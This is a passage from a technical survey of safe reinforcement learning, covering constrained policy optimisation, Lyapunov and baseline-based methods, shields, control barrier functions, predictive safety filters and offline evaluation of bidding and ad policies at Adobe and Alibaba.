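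Achiam and colleagues observed this delay in their four-legged robot. Under the Lagrangian method, it stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Harm then rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. A very high starting weight of 1,000 prevented violations in two simpler tasks, but it could greatly reduce reward. It also doesn't give lasting protection, because the weight falls while the robot is harmless and may be low by the time the robot discovers something dangerous. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the Lagrangian method makes a policy safe only asymptotically, meaning after enough training.

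One improvement is to aim below the limit at first. Liu and colleagues add a safety margin that shrinks as episodes accumulate, so the penalty on harm rises sooner. This keeps total violation below a fixed amount when no safe policy is known. However, their total lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. If the limit is one bump per episode, a robot that alternates between two bumps and none has a total violation of at most one bump, however long it runs, even though it exceeds the limit in every other episode.

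### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit. Unlike the Lagrangian method, CPO recalculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update and keeps each new policy close to the last one. It sets the weight so that the next policy's predicted harm meets the limit, which stops the weight from lagging behind changes in the policy. Keeping the policies close together makes those predictions more reliable.

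The prediction starts from the current policy's cost and adds the change expected from the new policy's actions:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy. The average is over the new policy's actions in the states that the *current* policy visits, so it is easy to estimate from recent episodes. But the new policy will visit somewhat different states, so CPO limits the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a small amount $\delta$. The set of policies within that limit is called the trust region.

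The error that remains has a provable limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. So the theorem permits some violation and bounds its size. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, $\delta$ at 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ at only 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step can cost at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. To bring the permitted excess down to 1 with the same $\epsilon_C$, $\delta$ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller.

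Achiam and colleagues derive an update that never breaks the limit, provided the first policy is safe. The update subtracts a penalty for every departure from the current policy, and with a discount factor close to 1, the penalty is so steep that the policy hardly changes. They replace the penalty with a trust region to allow larger steps. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a later method with stricter constraints, made the same substitution for the same reason.

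The practical algorithm departs further from the theory. It uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, estimates both from a sample of episodes, and shortens any step that appears to break the limit. If a bad step has already produced an unsafe policy and no permitted update exists, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost. To leave a margin for error, it can also add the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the robot's cost.

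In the experiments, a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid ran in circles. The point mass and the four-legged robot also collected apples among bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there in every task, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. In most tasks, the comparison used the cost including the early charge, because the algorithm constrained that total. In a separate test, the charge nearly eliminated violations of the true limit, which were small even without it.

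Later papers disagree on whether CPO counts as safe during training. Chow and colleagues say it does, while Vignola and colleagues list it among methods that ensure safety only at convergence. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO most exactly, as bounding the size of the worst violation at each update. This is an advantage over the Lagrangian method, and the experiments suggest it is larger than the theorem alone implies, but a single bad update can still cause harm.

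### Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues' algorithm for cases where a safe policy is known, and DOPE, from Bura and colleagues, keep every policy within the limit with high probability. Both count how often they have tried each action in each state. When an action has few trials, they add a margin to its estimated cost to discourage dangerous experiments and a bonus to its estimated reward to encourage informative ones. They then use linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

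At the start the margins are so wide that not even a perfectly safe policy passes. Both algorithms therefore begin with a baseline policy whose expected cost $c_b$ is known and strictly below the limit $d$. (Liu and colleagues show how to do without the exact value of $c_b$.) OptPess-LP runs the baseline until its pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between $c_b$ and $d$. DOPE runs it for a number of episodes fixed in advance, of the order of

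$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{(d-c_b)^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode.

The baseline's margin $d-c_b$ still matters afterwards. Suppose the warehouse limit is one bump, the best policy causes exactly one, and the estimate for any policy is uncertain by 0.4 bumps. The best policy's pessimistic cost is then 1.4, so the algorithm can't run it alone, but it could mix it with the baseline. If the baseline causes no bumps, giving it a 40 per cent share lowers the pessimistic cost to 1. If the baseline causes half a bump, the share has to be 80 per cent. If it causes 0.8, no mixture meets the limit, and the robot has to follow the baseline until the uncertainty has fallen by half. Halving the margin doubles the share the baseline needs, which also doubles the reward lost while the uncertainty lasts.

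The regret bounds contain the margin for this reason. Over $K$ episodes, and again apart from logarithmic factors, OptPess-LP loses at most the order of

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_b}\sqrt{S^3AK} \;+\; \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(d-c_b)^2,\ d-c_b\}}$$

For long runs the first term dominates, and the corresponding term for DOPE is

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_b}\,S\sqrt{AK}$$

which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$, or ten for a problem with 100 states.

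DOPE improves the bound by combining the bonus on reward with a second form of optimism, choosing the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. This could make a dangerous policy look safe, so Bura and colleagues make the margin on cost large enough to cover the difference between the favourable model and the true one.

They compared the algorithms on small problems, including one about streaming media to a device. The player's buffer holds up to 20 packets, and in each of ten steps a base station chooses between a fast and a slow service. The aim is to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times on average. The baseline was the best policy that used the fast service only once. Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP broke the limit, while an algorithm that relied on optimism alone broke it significantly. DOPE's regret grew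 steadily at first and then more slowly, but OptPess-LP had not yet explored enough for its regret growth to slow.

Bura and colleagues also tried other baselines and found that less cautious ones gave modestly lower regret. They infer that the exact choice of baseline is not crucial, but it would matter for a baseline close to the limit. For the streaming problem, the formula for the length of DOPE's first phase gives about 550,000 episodes if the baseline uses the fast service once on average, and 35 million if it uses it 4.5 times. The formula omits constants, so the ratio of 64 is more informative than either number.

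Some algorithms need no known baseline but give up part of the protection. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues analyse a version that may run unsafe policies during its first episodes, which it uses for estimation. Every later policy is safe with high probability, so the total violation is bounded however long the run, even though safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) guarantees the safety of the final learned policy. If small violations by that policy are acceptable, the algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. Ruling out violations multiplies that number by $H^2/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ measures how much room the limit leaves. With ten steps per episode ($H = 10$) and $\zeta = 0.5$, this is a factor of 400.

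Both bounds assume that some policy is strictly safe (Slater's condition). Zuo and Stradi point out that a known baseline provides more information than this condition alone.

### Turning one limit into a limit for each state

Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that meets the limit and derive from it a separate condition for each state. Any policy that satisfies all of these conditions also meets the overall limit.

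Suppose a robot may pass through at most five obstacles on average on its way to a destination. The baseline passes through two and takes 30 steps, so it leaves three of the five unused, or 0.1 per step. The Lyapunov function $L(x)$ is the number of obstacles the baseline would still meet from state $x$, plus 0.1 for each step it would still take. At the start this comes to $2+3=5$, the limit. A new policy $\pi$ is permitted if, in every state,

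$$c(x) + \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,L(x') \le L(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. On a clear square with $L=1.5$, for example, the robot may move towards squares where $L$ averages 1.5 or less. If the square contains an obstacle, the average must be 0.5 or less. In expectation, $L$ falls at each step by at least the harm done there, so the total harm from the start cannot exceed five. (Control engineers use Lyapunov functions in a similar way to show that a system loses energy and settles down.)

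The algorithm picks the permitted policy with the best estimated result, makes it the new baseline, recalculates $L$ and repeats. When the transition probabilities are known, every policy in the sequence is safe and none is worse than the one before, but the sequence may stop short of the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted set contains an optimal policy only if the baseline is already close to one, which they concede is hard to verify. With a limit of five obstacles and episodes of up to 200 steps, their condition requires even a baseline that never touches an obstacle to differ from the optimal policy by at most one part in 16,000 of its action probabilities in any state.

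In practice the method did much better than this condition suggests. On a grid of 625 squares, where one move in 20 went in a random direction, it consistently found safe policies that performed well. Simpler methods that also replace the overall limit with stricter local ones were safe but hardly improved on the baseline. The Lagrangian policies began to break the limit as the obstacles became denser.

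When the transition probabilities are unknown, neural networks have to estimate the baseline's remaining cost and time, so safety depends on the accuracy of those estimates. To make these tests harder, Chow and colleagues started from randomised policies. Once the algorithm had found a safe policy, all later policies were safe, while Lagrangian training was more prone to violations even after an extensive search for the best Lagrange multiplier. The tests show that the method can preserve safety, but they do not cover a learner that must be safe from its first episode. The method was also hard to apply to continuous actions such as motor forces, a problem that *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addresses.

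### Learning without violations beyond small tables

OptPess-LP and DOPE count visits to each state, so they work only when there are few states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation to problems where the environment can be described by a linear function of known features. Its algorithm falls back on the safe policy in only a logarithmic number of episodes.

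For robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, recent methods learn a model of the robot's motion and estimate the model's uncertainty. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, explores optimistically but switches to its cautious starting policy when a pessimistic forecast requires it. The researchers prove that SOOPER stays safe throughout learning and that its regret is bounded, and they tested it on real hardware. Vignola and colleagues object that such methods tend to be too conservative and that they reward exploration with a bonus that engineers have to tune carefully.

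Their own algorithm, sampling-based safe reinforcement learning, avoids both the bonus and an explicit search for the worst possible model. Given a prior model of the machine and a policy that is safe in every model within the known error bound, it works as follows:

1. Before learning, it draws many random models around the prior one, enough that at least one is very probably close to the truth.
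2. Before each episode, it trims every model to agree with the data collected so far.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in all the models.
4. It also requires the policy to visit situations that are uncertain enough to be informative. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, this requirement changes nothing.
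5. When no safe policy is informative enough, it stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

A policy that is safe in all the models is also safe on the real machine, because one of the models is close to the machine and the tightened limit covers the difference. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit, and exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is nearly the best that the algorithm can reach from its initial safe policies by gradual changes, without passing through an unsafe one. The theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm will find a much better policy that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones.

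The number of models the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine's state. If two quantities require 66,000 models for a 95 per cent chance of a close match, four similar ones require about 1.45 billion. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, so the evidence that the practical version is safe comes from experiments rather than the proof.

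In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart from a hanging start, the algorithm stayed within the limit in every episode of all five runs and came close to the best possible reward. A variant that checked the limit only in the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. The average model can look safe even when several plausible models predict an accident.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions. For this test, the algorithm first learned from recorded drives and used a group of neural networks instead of the models in the proof. Over three runs, it earned more reward than the policy learned from the recordings and stayed within the limit, while a variant that used the networks' average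 lost more energy in collisions. The result is encouraging for a fast machine with delayed controls, but three runs are too few to show that violations are rare. Someone also had to carry the car back to the start after each episode.

All of these guarantees apply to total expected cost, so a robot can offset a dangerous moment by being careful for the rest of the journey. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by limiting the expected cost of each step separately. It assumes only that a safe policy exists, not that one is known in advance. In exchange, it allows violations during exploration, but bounds their total by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

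## Overriding unsafe actions with a backup controller

A limit on expected harm still permits some accidents, which may be tolerable when a warehouse robot bumps a shelf but not when a car hits someone. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) poses a stricter problem, in which the probability of ever reaching a failure state must be zero. One approach lets the learner propose any action, while a trusted mechanism checks each proposal before the machine carries it out and replaces any that could lead to failure.

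### A safe set, a model and a backup

Overriding unsafe actions requires a set of safe states, a model that predicts where an action could lead, and a backup controller that can keep the machine in that set from then on. An action is allowed if every possible next state the model predicts is in the set.

The safe set has to exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car is undamaged until it goes over the edge, but well before that it reaches a point where braking can no longer save it. At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, so every position less than 40 m from the edge is outside the safe set at that speed.

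This backup controller is a different kind of baseline from the retailer's coupon rule, which matters for what it earns. A backup controller may make no progress on the task, for example if it simply stops the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller need not offer the same functions as the advanced one it replaces. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write that keeping a machine safe is generally easier than controlling it well.

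A backup controller has to work from every state in the safe set, including states that only an experimenting learner would reach. In this respect it has to meet a higher standard than a retailer's coupon rule, which the retailer can judge by average revenue in the situations that usually arise.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s, combines an advanced controller, a simpler backup and a decision module that switches between them. In safe reinforcement learning, the advanced controller is the learner. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify only the backup and the decision module before use. If both are correct, the machine stays safe whatever the learner proposes, so the learner can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

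The decision module has to switch while the backup can still succeed. If it checks the car every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 m between checks, so the module must hand over at least 42 m from the cliff. Switching at 80 m would also be safe, but it would keep the learner off road it could use. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) names balancing safety and performance as one of the design's two main difficulties. The other is the sudden jump when control switches, which the paper reduces by mixing the two controllers' outputs. However, a mixture of two safe commands is not always safe. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands steers the car into the tree.

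In the original design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, which would end the learning at the first mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network when this is safe, and retrains the network while the system runs so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. The test cases include an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically, and a rover crossing a field of obstacles.

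Requiring a certified backup also rules out many controllers that work well but are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance certification of the backup. In one case study, this approach provably prevents collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

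All these versions depend on an accurate model of the machine. If engineers certified the car's brakes on a dry road, the 42 m threshold is too short on a wet one, and the decision module will switch to the backup controller too late.

### Shields built from a written rule

A shield is a filter that engineers compute in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues write these statements in temporal logic, which has exact operators for "always" and "at the next step".

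One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds each time it opens or closes. The engineers know that between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open. They don't know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the learner has to learn this.

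The algorithm treats the problem as a game. In each round, the environment chooses the flows and the controller sets the valve. The controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. The game for the tank has 602 states. The algorithm finds the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions that lead to one of these states whatever the environment does.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody draws water. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres.

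A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the learner's choice when that choice is unsafe. Replacement also works with a finished policy that cannot be retrained. During training, however, the designer must decide how the learner should treat a rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues tried penalizing the rejected action and, alternatively, assigning it the reward its replacement earned. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only a learner that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalties found the best route. Under either rule, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

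The shield guarantees that the learner never breaks the rule, provided the environment behaves as the model allows. It also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later action could prevent.

If a burst pipe delivers 3 litres per second, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. The algorithm counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so the shield then permits every action instead of becoming more cautious. An engineer using such a shield should therefore add an alarm and a separate emergency procedure for behaviour outside the model.

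Mistakes in the rule itself are harder to notice, because the shield still works as designed. If the rule only requires a car to keep to its lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit, the shield would not stop the car for a child in the road.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Shielding also shortened learning considerably in the water tank but made no difference to the score in the video game. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. The models of the two grid worlds were exact, so those experiments don't show how well a shield tolerates errors in its model.

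### Control barrier functions

A shield works through a finite list of states, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. A control barrier function summarises the robot's safety in a single number $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every action $u$ to satisfy

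$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The nearer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. On the edge itself it may not move outwards at all.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall $h$ metres away, and let $\alpha(h)=2h$, so that its speed may not exceed $2h$ metres per second. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds can apply this rule by letting the robot close at most a fifth of the gap in each step. The robot may move 0.2 m in a step when it is 1 m from the wall, but only 0.1 m when it is 0.5 m away. If it always drives as fast as the rule allows, the gap shrinks from 1 m to 0.8 m, then to 0.64 m, and to about 0.11 m after ten steps, but it never reaches zero.

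The filter changes the learner's proposed action as little as it can. At 1 m from the wall, it leaves unchanged a proposed speed of 1.5 m/s but reduces 3 m/s to 2 m/s.

Some earlier versions of the method never let $h$ fall inside the safe set, so the robot could not have approached the wall at all. The newer condition is no stricter than necessary. Ames and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that if some controller can keep a machine inside a closed and bounded set, then there is an $\alpha$ for which the machine can always meet the condition.

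The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed at will. Slowing down along the limit from 2 m/s means braking at 4 m/s². A robot that can manage only 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall from 1 m away. The engineer has to build the limited brakes into $h$, for instance by subtracting the stopping distance from the gap:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest braking available.

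A faulty sensor can void the guarantee too. Suppose the distance sensor reads 0.1 m too high. When the robot reaches the wall, the sensor still shows 0.1 m, so the filter still allows a speed of 0.2 m/s.

As a precaution, designers can place the edge of the safe set short of the wall, say by 20 cm. If a disturbance then pushes the robot 5 cm over that edge, $h$ is −0.05 and the condition requires the robot to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. Ames and colleagues consider this pull back towards the safe set an important practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors may push any real machine outside the set.

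It is hard to find a suitable $h$ for a complicated machine. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), about an F-16 jet, derives one from a backup controller. A state counts as safe if the backup can fly the aircraft from there to a known safe region without breaking a limit. The filter blends the desired command with the backup's, and gives the backup full control at the edge of the safe set. This avoids the problem of the car and the tree, because the filter does not blend commands where a wrong one would be dangerous.

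### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a description of the whole safe set. Instead, it looks for an escape plan at every step. The filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed in 2018 works as follows:

1. It receives the learner's proposed action.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal, breaks no limit, and ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe.
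3. If it finds one, it carries out the first action and keeps the rest as a backup plan.
4. If it finds none, it searches for a shorter plan. With an accurate model, the unused part of the last plan always qualifies. Once the machine reaches the small region, the simple controller takes over.

The filter predicts with a model estimated from data, and the error grows with each predicted step. It therefore uses tighter limits the further ahead it plans. In the paper's experiment, the filter plans 20 steps ahead, and the formula tightens the limits by 2 per cent for the next step and by about 38 per cent for the last.

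The filter guarantees that, with at least a chosen probability, the machine never breaks a limit. This requires the estimated error bounds to hold at every step, not only on average, and the machine to be controllable enough to correct small deviations from a plan. The filter also avoids plans that pass through states where the model is too uncertain.

In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to swing up from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without going past 185. The model started with only a little data from around the hanging position. The small safe region covered low speeds within 30 degrees of hanging, where the motor could simply switch off. The learner succeeded after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits.

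A small model error can still leave the filter unable to find a plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second search with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the machine back towards states where the original filter works. This helps when a brief violation is tolerable, such as a motor running slightly too hot, but not when the harm is irreversible, as in a collision.

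### What filtering costs the learner

Filters limit what a learner can explore. The best behaviour may lie close to the limits, where the filter intervenes most, and the learner gains no experience of actions it never carries out. Oh and colleagues cite control studies in which a learner that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions and the machine "chattered", swinging back and forth between the learner's actions and the filter's corrections.

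A perfect safety filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the machine out of the largest possible safe set, does not lower the best reward a learner can earn safely. The theorem that proves this treats the filter as part of the learner's environment, both during and after training. The filter makes every policy safe, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy. It also leaves that best policy unchanged, so a learner using the filter can earn just as much. Because the filter is a fixed rule, the filtered environment is still an ordinary MDP, in which standard algorithms converge as usual. If chattering (rapid switching between the learner's actions and the filter's) lowers the reward, the learner can discover this and avoid actions that trigger the filter.

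In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues report no violations during training and final rewards at least as high as those of unfiltered learners.

The theorem only partly resolves the objection, because engineers rarely have a perfect filter. An engineer who does not know how slippery a road is must assume it is very slippery, which shrinks the safe set and may exclude the best policy. Oh and colleagues themselves warn that an overly restrictive filter can limit performance. The theorem also covers only what the learner eventually achieves, not how long that takes.

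The choice of backup can shrink the set further. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, criticises all three as short-sighted because they judge the learner's policy by whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed after the next action. Suppose a car's only backup is to brake to a standstill. Standing still on a railway crossing is unsafe, so the filter never lets the car onto the tracks, although driving straight across would be safe. A second backup that continues to the far side would solve this particular problem, but the designer has to anticipate the need for it.

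A filter can allow exploration if it learns too. The pendulum's filter became more permissive as the learner collected data with the filter running. Shielded learners can also learn faster because they waste less time on failures. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a learner that proposed an unsafe action could update its estimates for both the rejected action and its replacement, so it learned about two or more actions in one step.

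### Shields from past data

According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues reduce this need by building the shield from the records of a baseline policy. Engineers still have to specify which states are unsafe, which are the goal, and which transitions are possible, but they no longer have to know how likely each transition is.

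The method counts the recorded transitions and puts an interval around each estimated probability. If an action appears $N$ times in a state, the estimate can be off by up to

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted probability of error for that one transition. With 750 possible transitions and a total error rate of 10 per cent, 100 observations determine a probability to within about 0.22, and 10,000 to within 0.022.

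For every state and action, the algorithm then calculates the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, using the least favourable probabilities inside the intervals. It permits the action if the resulting risk of failure is below a threshold $\theta$. With high probability, every action the shield permits also meets the threshold in the real environment.

This guarantee is weaker than one that keeps the whole policy's failure probability below $\theta$. The calculation assumes that the system behaves as safely as possible after the action, and it ignores risks already taken. Suppose an action has a 19 per cent chance of failure and otherwise returns the system to the same state, which also has a risk-free route to the goal. With $\theta$ at 20 per cent and accurate estimates, the shield permits this action every time. A policy that takes it up to ten times before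 using the safe route fails 88 per cent of the time.

Galesloot and colleagues first apply the shield to the baseline, removing its unsafe actions and dividing their probability equally among the safe ones. They then run SPIBB, which falls back on this corrected baseline where data are scarce, whereas ordinary SPIBB would keep any unsafe actions from the original.

They tested the shield with SPIBB and with DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions. The four simulated problems were randomly generated MDPs with traps, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts and 117,649 states. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average result and the average of the ten worst runs.

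With few records, the shielded methods consistently did better than the unshielded ones. With many records, the two performed similarly, so the shield did not prevent the methods from learning nearly optimal policies in these problems. The benefit was greatest in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than the average unshielded run, whatever the amount of data. On the frozen lake, the shielded policies learned from small data sets avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

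These results need some caution because Galesloot and colleagues inferred safety from the sign of the average reward, since only unsafe states carried a penalty. A negative average proves that a policy sometimes fails, but a policy can also fail sometimes and still have a positive average. The baselines were also poor. By the paper's formula, they acted at random half the time, and 95 per cent of the time in the boat problem, so a shield had many obvious mistakes to remove. A hospital's protocol or a tuned robot controller would make fewer such mistakes.

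The threshold is also hard to set. When data are scarce, the intervals can be so wide that no action passes. The algorithm then permits the action closest to the threshold and others almost as safe, but the guarantee no longer holds. As data accumulate, the intervals narrow and riskier actions pass the same threshold, so in some of the problems the corrected baseline performed worse with more data.

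## Can past data replace live trials in digital marketing?

Shops and advertising platforms rarely need the backup controllers that protect robots, because a single coupon or bid seldom does lasting damage and losses build up over days. They also have far more records than hospitals or factories, so marketing is the field where proof from past data has the best chance of replacing live trials. Work at the software company Adobe supports this idea, but experiments at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba show where it fails.

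### What a marketing system has to protect

In digital marketing, the baseline is the policy already in use, such as an online shop's discount rule or a bank website's method for choosing which offer each visitor sees. On an advertising platform, it is a bidding policy, which advertisers use because nobody could set a price by hand for every impression (each showing of an advertisement to a user).

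*Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo et al., 2022) studies a policy that adjusts an advertiser's bid through the day. The state is the time left, the budget left and the budget spent. The reward is the total value of the impressions won, and bidding ends when the budget runs out.

A policy that keeps bidding too high spends the budget on expensive sales, and one that keeps bidding too low leaves the money unspent. Both problems come from repeated bids, so a single very high bid is acceptable if the day's total is still good. Mou and colleagues therefore require the expected value of a day's bidding to stay within a set amount of the deployed policy's. Advertisers also watch their return on investment (revenue divided by spending) and the cost of each sale.

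### Adobe's case for proof from records

Past data are especially attractive when a policy's benefits take a long time to appear. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh distinguish clicks per visit from clicks per visitor, which they call lifetime value, in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*. Under the first policy in their illustration, half of all visits produce a click, but nobody returns. Under the second, four people make 17 visits and click six times. A test that counts each visit separately would wrongly favor the first policy, which gets more clicks per visit (0.5 against 0.35) but only a third as many per visitor (0.5 against 1.5).

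Theocharous and colleagues used records from two banks' websites. One campaign had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, and the other had twelve offers and four million. Each bank showed random offers to some visitors throughout the campaign. The researchers trained policies on the other visitors' records, then used importance weighting on the random group's records to compute lower confidence bounds on the policies' performance. The policy trained for the long term had the best bounds on clicks per visitor, while a policy trained only for the next click had the best bounds on clicks per visit.

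Only about 5 per cent of visits were return visits, so episodes were short, which kept their weights manageable. With seven offers, the random rule shows each one with probability 1/7, and the new policy shows its top offer 90 per cent of the time. Each visit can therefore multiply an episode's weight by up to 6.3, so two visits give a weight of at most about 40.

This is good evidence that a company can compare long-term policies without deploying them. But Theocharous and colleagues did not test the learned policies live, so the study doesn't show whether the bounds held. The evidence also depended on a live experiment that the banks had already run, in which random offers made up about 10 per cent of interactions in the first campaign and 6 per cent in the second.

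### Alibaba's ten policies

Alibaba's engineers used to train bidding policies in a simulator built from past auctions. The simulator scores a policy by the value it wins, as a share of the most anyone could have won with hindsight. Mou and colleagues compared ten policies' simulator scores with their results in live A/B tests.

| Simulator rank | Simulator score | Live result | Live rank |
|---|---|---|---|
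| 1 | 0.9118 | −2.50% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.8731 | +3.10% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.8656 | −3.20% | 10 |
| 4 | 0.8656 | +1.20% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.8594 | +4.30% | 2 (tied) |
| 6 | 0.8563 | +4.30% | 2 (tied) |
| 7 | 0.8535 | +4.40% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8434 | −1.50% | 8 |
| 9 | 0.8428 | +3.60% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.8111 | +3.80% | 4 |

The policy the simulator ranked first came ninth in live tests, and the one it ranked seventh came first. The simulator's top five policies averaged +0.6 per cent in those tests, while its bottom five averaged +2.9 per cent. Ten policies are too few to show that the simulator ranks policies backwards, and the live results are given without margins of error. Still, a company that trusted the ranking would have deployed one of the three policies that lost value.

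All ten policies scored above 0.81, so the comparison tests only whether the simulator can rank high-scoring policies. Mou and colleagues concede that a score below 0.7 can indicate a poor policy, and that higher scores make good live performance more likely. A simulator may therefore help reject bad policies even if it cannot pick the best one.

They identify two main gaps between the simulator and the platform. The real auction first uses rough estimates to narrow about a million advertisers to about a hundred, then chooses the winner from those. The first stage produces too much data to process, so the simulator contains only auctions in which the advertiser reached the second stage. A policy that bids higher would enter auctions that the simulator lacks. The simulator also replays past prices, whereas real prices depend on what other advertisers bid and can change during training.

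This evidence is a stronger argument against simulators than against all methods of proof from past data. Theocharous and colleagues avoided simulators because accurate ones are hard to build for advertising. Importance weighting uses real outcomes, which already reflect both stages of the auction. However, it would not have helped Alibaba, because the deployed policy always makes the same bid in the same state. Randomising the bids would not be enough, because if each of 48 bids in a day could multiply the weight by 6.3, as in the first bank's campaign, the largest weight would be about $10^{38}$.

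### A band around the deployed bid

Mou and colleagues' remedy is to explore on the platform itself while staying close to the deployed policy. For a chosen part of the day, the system picks its bids from the band

$$[\mu_s(s)-\xi,\ \mu_s(s)+\xi]$$

where $\mu_s(s)$ is the deployed policy's bid in state $s$. For the rest of the day, it follows the deployed policy exactly.

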